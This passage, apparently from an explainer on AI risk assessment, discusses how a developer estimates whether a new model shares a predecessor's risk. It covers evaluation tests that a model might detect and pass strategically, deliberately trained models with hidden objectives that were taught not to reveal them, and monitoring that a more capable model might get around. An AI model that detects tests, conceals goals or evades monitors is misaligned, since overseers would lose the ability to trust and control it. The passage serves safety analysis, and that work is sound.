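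Waiting for the new model to build up its own record reduces the doubt very slowly. A model with a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe still has a 99% chance of a clean year, so if the old risk is practically zero, one clean year reduces the 10% doubt about resemblance to only 9.9%. Reducing it to 5% would take about 74 years. The developer could learn much sooner from smaller, more frequent failures, if it can show that they have the same causes as catastrophes.

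### What could raise the chance of resemblance

To raise *s* from 0.9 to 0.99, a developer needs evidence that is eleven times as likely if the new model shares the old risk as if it doesn't. A test would provide this if every model with the old risk passed it and only one in eleven of the others did. If the others detected the test and nine in ten of them passed, a pass would raise *s* only to 0.91. Useful tests therefore put both models in the same difficult situations, including some that only the new model can handle, and are hard for a model to detect.

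Developers can also compare how the models learned. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.5 its full training code and asked it to rate each practice environment, from 0 to 100, on how strongly it might encourage a model to seek power or pursue broad goals in the world. None scored above 18, excluding a few on which the grader failed to run. This is direct evidence about training and does not depend on the new model's behaviour. But the grader was the previous Claude model, so it may have missed problems that affect both models.

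Anthropic has also deliberately trained misaligned models to learn how easily a harmful goal arises. Small changes to its normal methods did not readily produce coherent or subtle misalignment. When researchers used heavy-handed training to give one model a hidden objective, it readily revealed the objective until they trained it further not to. Most of these experiments used models from Claude Haiku 3.5 to Claude Sonnet 4. By the time of Mythos Preview, Anthropic considered the capability gap large enough to significantly limit its confidence in these results.

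Examining a model's internal activity could be more useful than behavioural tests for detecting a model that would misbehave only later, since a tendency that never affects behaviour in tests may still leave internal traces. Anthropic takes some reassurance from this kind of work but says it has done only a limited amount on recent models.

A developer can also lower the floor by reducing *r*. Anthropic's update separates the risk that a model attempts something harmful from the risk that the attempt succeeds. If monitoring and restricted access stop nine attempts in ten, *r* falls from 1% to 0.1% and the floor falls from 0.1% to 0.01%. Raising *s* to 0.99 would lower the floor by the same amount. A developer can test such safeguards directly by having people or other models attempt the harm in a secure copy of the system, though a more capable model may find a way around them that the testers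 missed.
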